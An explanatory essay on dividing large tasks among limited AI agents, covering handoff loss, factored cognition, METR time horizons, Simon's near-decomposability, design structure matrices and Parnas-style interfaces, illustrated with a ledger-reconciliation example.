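# Splitting large tasks among limited AI workers, and what is lost by splitting

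## What it means to split a task among limited AI workers

Task decomposition means dividing a large piece of work into parts that different workers complete and someone then combines. Factories, armies and software teams have long depended on it. Developers now do the same with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that read instructions, use tools and act over many steps. One agent may hand out parts of a job to others, or a series of agents may pass the job along. An agent can read only so much text at once and get only so far through a job before going wrong, so a large enough job has to be split. Problems then start because each worker lacks some knowledge of the whole job.

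### One ledger, two ways

Suppose a company wants to reconcile a year of its accounts. It has to match each of the 12,000 payments in its books to one of roughly as many lines in its bank statements, and explain whatever is left over. One AI agent can work through the entries in order, from January to December. Everything it has read and written stays available to it, so when it reaches a refund in September, it can look back and find the March payment the refund belongs to. But by then, a great deal of that text has nothing to do with the entry it is working on.

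Suppose twelve agents each take one month of the same year. The January agent matches what it can and writes a note for the February agent with the closing balance and a list of payments that the bank has not yet cleared. The February agent reads the note, does its own month and writes a note for the next agent. No agent reads much more than a twelfth of the books. But the March agent found a clean match for that one payment, so it followed its instructions and left the payment out of its note. When the refund arrives in September, the agent for that month has nothing to pair it with. It books the refund as unexplained income or, worse, pairs it with some other payment of the same size.

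Each month here is a subtask, a part of a larger task that one worker receives with its own instructions and inputs. A worker is the person or AI agent that handles one subtask, with limits on its time, context or computation. A worker's context is everything it can read while it works, namely its instructions, inputs and earlier output. A single agent does the whole task in one growing context, as the agent that carried the whole year did. A handoff is the passing of work from one worker to another through a message, note or state description. Handoff loss is the drop in reliability caused by starting from that message instead of the full earlier work.

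Coupling is how much the right answer to one subtask depends on what happens in another. When bookkeeping is split by month, a salary that leaves the books and clears the bank in the same week creates almost no coupling between months. The closing balance couples every month to the one before, but this does little harm because the dependence is limited to a single number. Refunds are harder to handle because any payment might matter in a later month, and nobody can tell in March which ones will.

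### Why anyone splits

The simplest reason to split a task is that it is too big for one worker. The ledger may not fit into one context. Even if it fits, the agent's error rate per step may rise as its context grows, which is called context degradation. A fresh worker that starts with a short note avoids this.

The other reason to split a task is that almost anyone can check one payment against one bank line, while hardly anyone can look at a finished reconciliation of 12,000 payments and say whether it is right. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research lab Ought, applies this to training. The lab wanted machine learning to help with deliberation, so it needed examples of thinking for a system to learn from. The only concrete way it knew to get them was to record people deliberating through "explicit actions in narrow contexts". A model can then imitate the small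 steps, and running it many times scales up the thinking.

Small steps also give a supervisor intermediate work to check. The 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts process-based systems, in which people understand how the task is broken down and supervise the reasoning steps directly, with outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end while supervising only the final result. For the ledger, an outcome check compares the December balance with the bank's. The balances can agree even when the ledger contains two errors of 500 dollars that cancel each other. A person who reviews the individual matches has a chance of catching both errors.

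Improvements in models weaken some of these reasons for splitting a task more than others. Size matters less when a model has a larger context and can work for longer. But the person who has to check the work still reads no faster than before.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition means solving thinking tasks by recursively splitting them into small, self-contained subtasks. Ought introduces it with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You couldn't answer a technical question about a field of physics you have never heard of, because learning enough would take too long. In the thought experiment, you can then delegate up to 100 tasks during your 15 minutes to copies of yourself. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers arrive immediately.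 Each copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on.

The first layer of copies adds 25 hours of work. The second adds 2,500 hours, and the third adds a quarter of a million, which is more than a century of full-time work. Labour therefore stops being the constraint almost immediately, and the remaining constraint is whether the question can be divided into pieces small enough for each copy. The factored cognition hypothesis is that difficult thinking tasks in general can be divided this way. Two ideas in AI alignment rely on it: HCH, Paul Christiano's thought experiment of a person who answers a question by consulting copies of that person, and iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on the answers of such groups. Ought itself treated the hypothesis as an open question and tested it on people, in experiments that included a relay of programmers working on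 puzzles.

Ought says the contributions should be "mostly context-free" and come from agents "who don't know the big picture". This is a severe condition, because a worker must be able to do its subtask well without knowing the wider task. Checking whether a payment matches a bank line easily meets the condition, but checking whether someone is stealing from the company does not, at least when the work is split by month, because the evidence may be a supplier whose every invoice looks ordinary and whose address is the same as an employee's.

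One could write a subtask for that, asking a worker to list all suppliers who share an address with an employee. Any worker could do it knowing nothing else. But whoever writes the subtask has to think of it first, which takes some idea of how fraud works and what this company's books look like. Under the full hypothesis, the person writing the subtask is also a worker with 15 minutes.

The word "mostly" allows a worker to receive some background along with its question, whether one page or ten. Each added page makes the subtask easier to do properly, but every worker has to read it. If the background grows to include the whole ledger, the company pays for twelve agents that each read as much as a single agent doing the whole task would.

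### How much one worker can do in late 2026

The fifteen-minute figure was for people. For AI agents, the closest thing to a measured limit is the 50 per cent time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

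*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take a person around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the measurements with tasks far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

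The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. If the same margin applies to the November figure, its 40-hour work week could mean anything from about 17 to about 92 hours. The human times for the newer tasks may well be less reliable, since, as Faisal points out, most of them are estimates.

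Ordinary work seems harder for AI than METR's benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, close to the 15 minutes Ought had in mind for people. Unlike METR's tasks, work inside a company is seldom self-contained and well specified. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use.

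METR counts something as a single task only if it is a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So the horizon roughly measures how much coupled work one agent can handle. It doesn't limit work that separates cleanly, because one can always add workers.

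As the horizon grows, some splits that made sense in 2025 become pointless, and a single agent should do the job. How to split still matters for jobs above the horizon, and people keep finding larger jobs. It also matters below the horizon, because an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and few companies would accept that failure rate for a reconciliation.

### What a split can lose

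Set against one reasoner who sees everything and does not tire, the twelve agents can lose in these ways:

- Information goes missing, as when the September agent has to guess about a payment that a single agent would have looked up.
- Errors multiply along the chain, because a wrong balance in January makes February's wrong too, and a small chance of error in every month becomes a large one over the year.
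- Parts can be right locally and wrong together: the March agent dates payments by the day the company sent them, the April agent by the day they cleared, and a payment that straddles the two months counts twice.
- Coordination takes work, since every note that someone writes, reads or queries uses time and computation that could have gone into the ledger.
- Some ideas come only from seeing the whole, such as the suspicion that a supplier has been raising its prices by 1 per cent every month.
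- A checker who goes through the parts can approve all twelve months and still miss a fault that lies between them.

### A unit for adding up losses

To compare such losses one needs a common scale. Success probabilities multiply along a chain, which makes it awkward to say how much of the damage came from where. Their logarithms add. So let the loss of a step that succeeds with probability *p* be

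*L* = −ln *p*

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A step that never fails loses 0 nats and a coin toss loses 0.693. If a task has *n* steps and all of them must be right, then

*p*(total) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, and therefore *L*(total) = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ.

If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). For the whole task to succeed nine times in ten, each step must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

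Losses from handoffs are added to the same sum. Twelve agents, each handling one month, need eleven handoffs. If each handoff has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling the result, it loses 0.0202 nats, and all eleven lose 0.222. The chain's chance of a correct result is then 80 per cent, even if no agent mismatches a payment.

The sum is exact only if each *p* is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were, and nobody catches and repairs errors along the way. Average success rates can be very misleading. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If that agent repeated one of the tasks it always solves a hundred times, the loss would be close to zero, whereas a hundred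 independent steps with a 50% chance of success each would lose 69 nats.

Splitting a task with a loss of *L* nats into *k* pieces improves reliability only if the average piece, including its handoff, loses less than *L*/*k* nats. Making the pieces shorter does not guarantee this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time across that range, one half-hour piece loses 0.051 nats, while ten three-minute pieces lose 0.51 in total and all succeed only 60 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are separate jobs, not slices of longer ones, and a well-prepared slice may be easier than a stand-alone task of the same length. Splitting a five-hour task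 into half-hour pieces is more likely to help, because difficulty does rise with length over that range.

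## Testing whether a task comes apart: Simon's near-decomposability

We can add up losses piece by piece only if the task has pieces, and some tasks don't. A company would like to know whether its task does before it pays for twelve agents. The best-known account of the difference comes from Herbert Simon, a professor of administration who also worked on some of the first AI programs. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems usually consist of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. He made one argument about how long such systems take to build and another about how strongly their parts interact.

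### Two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora designed his watches so that ten parts make a stable subassembly, ten subassemblies make a larger one, and ten of those make a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the subassembly in his hands, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

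Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch if there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. At that rate, Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten additions, and nine attempts in ten succeed. Simon estimated that Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption as Hora, 100 parts against five, and needs 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Multiplying these two ratios and dividing by Hora's 111 assemblies gives about 3,600, close to Simon's figure.

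The exact ratio is about half that. Let *p* be the chance of a call during one addition, and *q* = 1 − *p*. A watchmaker needs 1/*q*ⁿ attempts on average to make *n* additions in a row, and the average attempt lasts (1 − *q*ⁿ)/*p* additions. The expected work is therefore

*E* = (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (*p* × *q*ⁿ)

With *n* = 1,000, Tempus needs 2.32 million additions per watch. With *n* = 10, Hora needs 10.57 additions per assembly and 1,174 per watch, so Tempus needs about 1,970 times as many. Simon's shortcut counted five additions for every attempt by Hora. That figure fits only interrupted attempts, and most of Hora's attempts run through all ten parts. Simon warned against taking his own estimate seriously.

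Hora makes 1,110 additions where Tempus makes 1,000, so he is less likely to finish a watch with no interruption at all, and his loss is higher, at 11.2 nats against 10.1. Splitting the work still puts him ahead, but only because he keeps each finished subassembly and redoes only the short piece that failed.

The parable also makes Hora's job easy. His finished subassemblies are always sound, ten of them join as easily as ten bare parts, and he notices every failure at once because the piece falls apart in front of him. An AI agent that mismatches a payment usually gets no such signal. If one finished subassembly in a hundred had a flaw that nobody saw, only a third of Hora's watches would work (0.99^111 ≈ 0.33). He would still be far ahead of Tempus if he could test each watch and throw away the bad ones, but without a test, two in three of his customers would get a broken watch.

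Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only 500 if the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting. With the clicks, the task splits perfectly among ten workers with one dial each. Without them, each dial still has one correct setting that doesn't depend on the others, but no worker can tell when it has found it, so the ten workers are no better off than one worker with all ten dials. A task therefore splits well only if the pieces have independent answers and someone can judge each piece before the others are done.

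### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon illustrates his argument about interaction with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has its own temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building. One thermometer per room is enough to track the changes after the first few hours.

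We can write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or small. Such a system is near-decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts, which are still not zero. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

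Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already worked out the mathematics. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate the theorem as follows. For any error you are willing to accept, if the links between groups are weak enough, you can calculate each group as if the others did not exist and stay within that error up to some time *T*. You can also follow each group's total at all times, including long after *T*, using one number per group. How weak the links must be depends on how fast each group settles internally, because it has to settle faster than anything escapes from it. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later worked out how the error depends on the strongest coupling between groups.

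A small case shows both stages. Take four rooms in two pairs, A₁ and A₂, and B₁ and B₂. Heat flows at rate 1 within a pair and at rate 0.01 between each room and each room of the other pair. The temperature of the first room then changes at the rate

dA₁/d*t* = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁) + 0.01(B₂ − A₁)

and the other three rooms have matching equations. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from this one shows that the difference within a pair shrinks at rate 2 + 0.02 = 2.02. Averaging over each pair and then subtracting shows that the difference between the two averages shrinks at rate 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, about fifty times slower.

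Suppose the rooms start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, and we measure time in hours. After two hours, A₁ and A₂ differ by less than 0.2 degrees, while the averages of the two pairs are still 18.5 degrees apart. If we ignored the B rooms, we would predict 25 degrees for the A rooms, which is close to the actual 24.2. After 100 hours we would still predict 25, but the A rooms have cooled to 15.2. If we instead tracked only the two averages, we would predict them exactly throughout, because every A room has the same link to every B room. With uneven links, the predictions would be a good approximation. If the rate between the pairs were 0.5, the two decay rates would be 3 and 2, and there would be no period in which each pair had settled internally while the pairs still differed.

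For a task, this would mean that a worker can work for a while without hearing from the others, and that a summary is enough when it does need to hear from them. The ledger's closing balance is a usable summary, like a room's temperature, but the refund depends on one particular payment, which no total can replace. A ledger entry also matters just as much six months later, whereas differences in temperature even out over time. The theorem covers linear systems, such as heat flow, and most tasks are nothing like that, so it can't prove that a task will split. But it does suggest asking whether each worker in a proposed split could do its part with only a summary of the others' work.

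The answer depends on where the system is divided. Yu and colleagues simulated a test power grid made of three identical networks with a few links between them, then replaced a section of the grid with a single averaged variable. The simplified grid behaved almost like the full one when that section was one of the three networks, but the results were far off when they drew the section's boundary arbitrarily.

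### From rooms to subtasks

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's ideas to AI agents and compares an agent's limited context with a person's limited attention and memory. This comparison explains why agents may need an organisation, but somebody has to fill in the matrix to find out whether a particular task suits one.

Engineers use a version of it called a design structure matrix, a square table with the same list of subtasks down the side and along the top. Yassine and Braha (2003), in *Complex Concurrent Engineering and the Design Structure Matrix Method*, put a mark in row A and column C if A needs information from C. A subtask's row therefore shows what it needs from other subtasks, and its column shows which subtasks use its output. To fill in a cell, one can ask whether a different result for the column's subtask would change the right answer to the row's subtask. It is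 easy to mark too many cells. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between AI agents, includes the rule that common inputs alone do not make two subtasks dependent, so twelve agents can all read the same bank statement without needing anything from each other.

Suppose the company sorts its suppliers into materials (M), transport (T) and office (O), and divides the year into halves. That gives six subtasks. Each number below is the number of entries that one subtask in a pair can't settle without the other. For example, the 14 entries are refunds from materials suppliers in the second half of the year for payments made in the first.

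| | M1 | M2 | T1 | T2 | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M1** | – | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **M2** | 14 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **T1** | 1 | 0 | – | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| **T2** | 0 | 1 | 11 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **O1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | – | 9 |
| **O2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | – |

Each number appears twice because the dependence runs both ways, so there are 39 such entries. If one agent takes the first half of the year and another takes the second, 34 of the 39 connect one agent's work to the other's. If three agents each take one group of suppliers, only five connect different agents' work, even though using more agents usually cuts more links. Those five are bank payments that cover suppliers from two groups, and the agents only have to tell each other how they divided them. But somebody must first sort the books and the bank lines by supplier. Splitting by month doesn't require this sorting,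 which is probably why people would think of it first.

Minimising the links between groups can't be the only rule, since a single group containing everything has none. Group size has to be set by what one worker can handle. Some items also belong in no group. For example, every agent needs the rule on whether a payment counts on the day the company sends it or the day it clears. *Synthesis and Implementation of Distributed Supervisory Controllers with Communication Delays* (2021) calls items with many dependencies "bus elements". Simon made the same exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. It makes sense to settle such items first and give everyone the result. For a subtask with strong links to just two groups, Yassine and Braha suggest letting the two teams overlap, with one person who belongs to both.

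*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) points out that the matrices of real complex systems, unlike this one, usually don't show neat blocks. It proposes separating the links by order of magnitude and looking for groups at each level. For a task, this would mean grouping by the strongest links first and then seeing how the weaker ones connect those groups.

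Subtasks that run one after another can be ordered so that each follows the ones it depends on, unless the dependencies form a loop. In Yassine and Braha's example, the designer of a heat exchanger needs the temperature to find the heat flux, the heat flux to find the heat transfer coefficient, and the coefficient to find the temperature. Someone has to guess one value and repeat the calculations until the results stop changing. A loop like that is best left with one worker, because splitting it would add handoffs to every repetition, and separate workers might keep undoing each other's results.

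A language model can help fill in the matrix. Koh (2023), in *Using a Large Language Model to generate a Design Structure Matrix*, tested this on a diesel engine for which experts had already published a matrix, and the model reproduced 357 of the 462 entries. Newer models would presumably do better, but more than a fifth of the entries in this test were wrong, and one missing link can send a refund to the wrong agent.

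Tasks made up of explicit constraints allow a more exact test. Say Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob can only do the afternoon, and Alice and Charlie can do either the morning or the afternoon. A worker scheduling only Charlie's meeting could validly choose the afternoon, but then Alice couldn't meet Bob. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents the choices in such a task as a graph, with a line between any two that appear in the same constraint. It then covers the graph with overlapping groups of choices, arranged in a tree, so that every constraint lies inside some group and the groups containing any one choice are connected in the tree. If each group has a valid solution and neighbouring groups agree on the choices they share, the solutions combine into a valid solution to the whole task.

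The treewidth of the graph is the smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one. It measures how many choices somebody has to consider together even with the best split. For a thousand choices, the treewidth is 1 if they form a chain in which each constrains only the next, and 999 if every choice constrains every other, in which case somebody has to consider all thousand together.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles written as stories. Showing a model only the conditions from the relevant group, instead of all of them, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 49.3 to 58.1 per cent and Llama-3-70B's from 21.5 to 36.5 per cent. These models are now old. They also had the story in both versions, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of focus than about working without a view of the whole. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver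 can solve these puzzles directly. Many practical tasks are also too ambiguous to write down as constraints.

### Where people cut

A matrix shows how much crosses a cut, but two cuts with the same number of links can differ in how easy they are to plan around. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines where people place subgoals when they plan a route. Participants learned a network of eight locations by making 30 trips through it, seeing only the links from their current location. The researchers then asked them which places they would visit on the way or set as a subgoal. They analysed answers from 806 people across 30 networks.

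They hypothesized that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the route much longer. This predicted the answers better than two rival theories that also derived subgoals from a general principle. Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations, predicted them even better. A bottleneck scores high because every trip from one side of the network to the other has to pass through it.

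One of the rival theories groups locations so that few links run between groups, much as one would with a design structure matrix. It predicted people's choices less well, partly because minimizing those links sometimes put the boundary away from the bottleneck. So after grouping the subtasks, it seems worth checking whether the handoff comes at a point that all the routes pass through. In the ledger, that might be the day the company has paid everything it owes a supplier and has no refunds outstanding. The next agent then needs to know only that the account is clear, however complicated the earlier months were.

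A subgoal doesn't always help. In a simulation on a simple grid, a subgoal halfway reduced the computation needed for planning with two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk, which could often have reached the goal without passing through that point. For the evidence on people, Correa and colleagues relied mainly on participants' own reports of their subgoals, and the instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help. Each participant also planned the whole route alone, so the study doesn't show that a good place for a subgoal is also a good place to hand the work to someone else.

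### When weak links matter

The effects of weak links can add up over a long task. Ignoring the other pair of rooms caused an error of less than a degree after two hours, but almost ten degrees after 100 hours. The same happens with discrete steps. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of needing a fact from the other side of the cut, a task of 20 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of never needing one. For a task of 1,000 steps, the chance is below 1 per cent (0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.007). Work that splits well when the job is small may therefore split badly when it is large, unless the workers exchange information along the way.

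A weak link can also be more important than a strong one. Simon's example is gravity, which is far weaker than the electrical forces but matters much more for stars and galaxies, because positive and negative charges cancel out inside small systems. In the ledger, the 14 refunds are a strong link, and missing one costs the price of a delivery. A supplier that shares an address with an employee is a single link, but missing it may let theft continue for years. For links already suspected, each cell could hold the expected cost of ignoring the link instead of a count. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that links cutting across the hierarchy matter less. He argued that their effects are nonlinear and so hard to predict in general.

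Simon acknowledged that near-decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems. He expected to find many of them in nature because, as with Hora's watches, things built from stable pieces are the ones that have time to form. His reasoning may also apply to the modules of a computer program or the departments of a firm, which people have built up piece by piece. It gives no reason to expect that tasks such as solving a mathematical puzzle or investigating a fraud will be near-decomposable.

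Simon also left open how much of the hierarchy people see in complex systems is in the world and how much comes from their own limits. If some complex systems have no such hierarchy, he wrote, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people have.

Anyone who plans a split faces the same problem, because planning usually starts with an outline. Simon noted that people draw a face this way, first its outline, then the eyes and mouth, then the details of each. An outline can show how the main parts relate and what is inside each of them. But a connection between a detail in one part and a detail in another "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost". A planner that lists its subtasks first and marks the dependencies afterwards may never think of such a connection. In the company's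 accounts, the supplier's address comes under purchasing and the employee's under payroll, and no line of the outline includes both.

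## Fixing the interfaces before the work is handed out

When one subtask depends on another, the workers can sort out the dependency as they go, or someone can settle it before they start. Settling it in advance requires an interface, a fixed agreement on how the subtasks depend on each other that lets each worker ignore everything else about the other subtasks. Programmers have argued about how to choose interfaces for more than fifty years, because a large program needs many authors and its parts have to fit together exactly.

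### One program, divided two ways

David Parnas complained in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that textbooks told programmers to divide a program into modules but usually gave no advice on where to divide it. He used "module" to mean a "responsibility assignment", a piece of work for one person or group. A module in this sense need not be a separate piece of the running program.

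His example is a program that indexes titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, so "cats chase mice" also gives "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". It then sorts all these lines alphabetically and prints them, so a reader who remembers only the word "mice" can still find the title.

One way to divide the program is by processing step. The first module reads the titles and stores them in memory, the second lists the shifts, the third sorts them and the fourth prints them, while a small fifth module runs the others in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would propose something like this. Each module works on tables that earlier ones left in memory, so the programmers all need to know how those tables are laid out, including that each memory cell holds four characters.

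In Parnas's alternative, only the author of the line-storage module knows how the program stores text. The other modules call functions such as CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*), which returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r*, and WORDS(*r*), which returns the number of words in line *r*. The shifting module offers similar functions for the shifted lines, and nobody using them can tell whether it stores the shifts or computes them on demand. The sorting module has a function that returns the shift in any given alphabetical position.

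Parnas then listed five decisions that a team might later want to change, and counted the modules that each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if divided by step | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | input | input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | every module | line storage |
| Packing four characters into a memory cell | every module | line storage |
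| Making an index of the shifts instead of storing them | shifting, sorting, printing | shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | sorting, printing | sorting |

Successive steps pass data to each other, so splitting a task between them exposes the format of the data, which people often change later. Parnas advised starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one to a module that hides it from the others.

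This helps even if nothing ever changes. The layout of the tables affects how fast every module runs, so the groups have to design it together before any of them can make much progress. They can agree on a few function names much sooner. To write the printing module in the first version, a worker also has to understand something about input, shifting and sorting. Parnas judged that the second version did not require this, which would matter a great deal to a worker with a small context.

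He had no measurements to support his argument. He called his judgement about which version was easier to understand subjective, and the index program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. He also warned that the second version could run slowly because its modules call each other constantly, unless a tool merges their code afterwards. Agents that had to message each other about every bank line would have the same problem, and they would have no tool to fix it.

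Splitting the ledger by month resembles Parnas's first division. If the bank changes the format of its statements, all twelve agents have to adapt. If one worker reads the statements and gives the others a plain list of dates, amounts and references, only that worker has to adapt. But this doesn't help with the September refund. Hiding a decision protects workers from details they don't need, and the September agent needs to know about the March payment.

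### Design rules

*Design Rules* (2000), by Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, turned this idea into a general account of design. Design rules are decisions, made before work on the parts begins, that everyone has to follow. They cover the architecture, which lists the modules and their roles, the interfaces through which modules connect, and the standards for testing whether a module conforms. Everything else stays hidden inside a module, and the people building it can change it without asking anyone. The book's main example was IBM's System/360 family of computers from the 1960s. Because the rules for connecting equipment stayed the same, other companies could later sell disk drives that plugged into IBM's machines.

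Reinstaller (2011), in *The Modularity of Technology and Organisations*, distinguishes modularity from near-decomposability, which people often treat as the same. A near-decomposable system is modular only if design rules govern the links between its parts, so that someone can replace one part with another that follows the same rules.

When three agents split the ledger by supplier, they still had to discuss the five bank payments they shared. They could work without talking if each agent claimed only the part of a payment that its own invoices add up to, and if a rule fixed the day on which a payment counts. A final check would then only need to confirm that the claims add up to each bank payment. But if a supplier had granted a discount on the combined invoice, the claims would add up to more than the payment, and no agent would know what to do about it.

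### What a fixed interface costs

Parnas found a mistake of this kind in his own design. His interface required the shifting module to list all the shifts of the first title before those of the second. No other module needed this order. The requirement ruled out a program that produced the shifts in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the sorting module with nothing to do. He concluded that the interface specified more than it should.

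The NK model, which Reinstaller takes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, is the easiest way to see how much a promise like this rules out. A system has *N* parts, and in the simplest version each has two possible settings. How well a part performs depends on its own setting and on those of *K* other parts, and the system's performance is the average over all parts. If *K* is zero, workers can improve each part separately and will reach the best design. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing one part affects all of them, so the performance of two designs that differ in a single setting is unrelated. Someone who improves the design one setting at a time then gets stuck at any design that performs better than all *N* designs one change away. The chance that a given design does so is 1/(*N* + 1). With 12 parts there are 2¹² = 4,096 designs, and the search would get stuck at an average of 4,096/13 ≈ 315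 of them.

Now suppose that someone fixes four of the 12 settings as an interface, and the other eight then fall into four independent pairs. Each pair has four combinations, so four workers can find the best remaining design in 16 trials between them. A single reasoner would have to try all 4,096 designs to be sure of finding the best one overall. But the interface excludes 15 of every 16 designs, and if whoever fixed it was guessing, the best design overall is probably one of those excluded. Knowing more about the problem improves the odds of keeping the best design, which is a reason to let one worker explore the problem for a while before anything is fixed.

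In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004), Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated what happens when a system is divided into the wrong modules. The designers didn't know which parts of the system depended on each other, so they could divide it into too many modules or too few. They then looked for improvements within each module. Designers with too few modules searched less and settled too early on an inferior design, while those with too many kept undoing each other's work and performance didn't improve.

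The ledger can produce such a cycle. Suppose the agents for March and April both record a payment that straddles the two months. Each sees that the payment is counted twice and deletes its own entry. Each then sees that the payment is missing and restores its entry. Both agents act sensibly on what they can see, but they could repeat this forever. A single agent with both months would keep one entry.

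Since cutting too finely did more damage in the simulations, a planner who can't tell whether two subtasks belong together should probably leave them together. But the simulated designers followed simple rules. Real workers might notice they were going in circles, and a limit on rounds would at least stop them.

### What organisations show

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of System/360 and then of its operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why large teams need so much coordination. If each of *n* workers has to coordinate with every other, the number of communication paths is

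*n*(*n* − 1)/2

because each worker has *n* − 1 partners and each path joins two workers. Twelve agents have 66 paths and 64 agents have 2,016. If the agents only need to read the same set of design rules, there are 64 readings and no conversations. The formula gives the worst case, since few projects need every pair to talk.

Brooks had tried to deal with this by giving all his programmers the project's full documentation, which was about five feet thick within six months. He thought Parnas's alternative, in which programmers see only the interfaces of other people's parts, was good design but "a recipe for disaster" if a project depended on those interfaces being complete and precise. In the anniversary edition twenty years later, he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. His original worry still applies to workers who can't see past the interface, because they have no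 way to discover that it is mistaken.

In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Melvin Conway argued that an organisation's designs copy its communication structure. He described a research organisation that built compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, for two programming languages. It put five people on the first compiler, which ended up working in five phases, and three on the second, which ended up working in three.

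The mirroring hypothesis holds that links between people in a project correspond to technical links in what they are making. Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 102 empirical studies for the 2010 version of *The Mirroring Hypothesis* and found support in 69 per cent of cases. Support was strongest within single firms, weaker across firms, and weakest in open collaborations such as open-source software, where contributors often worked on closely connected parts without much direct contact. Colfer and Baldwin explained that these contributors could all see the whole design as it developed and act on what they saw. Agents that share a code repository are in a similar position, if they have room in their context to read it.

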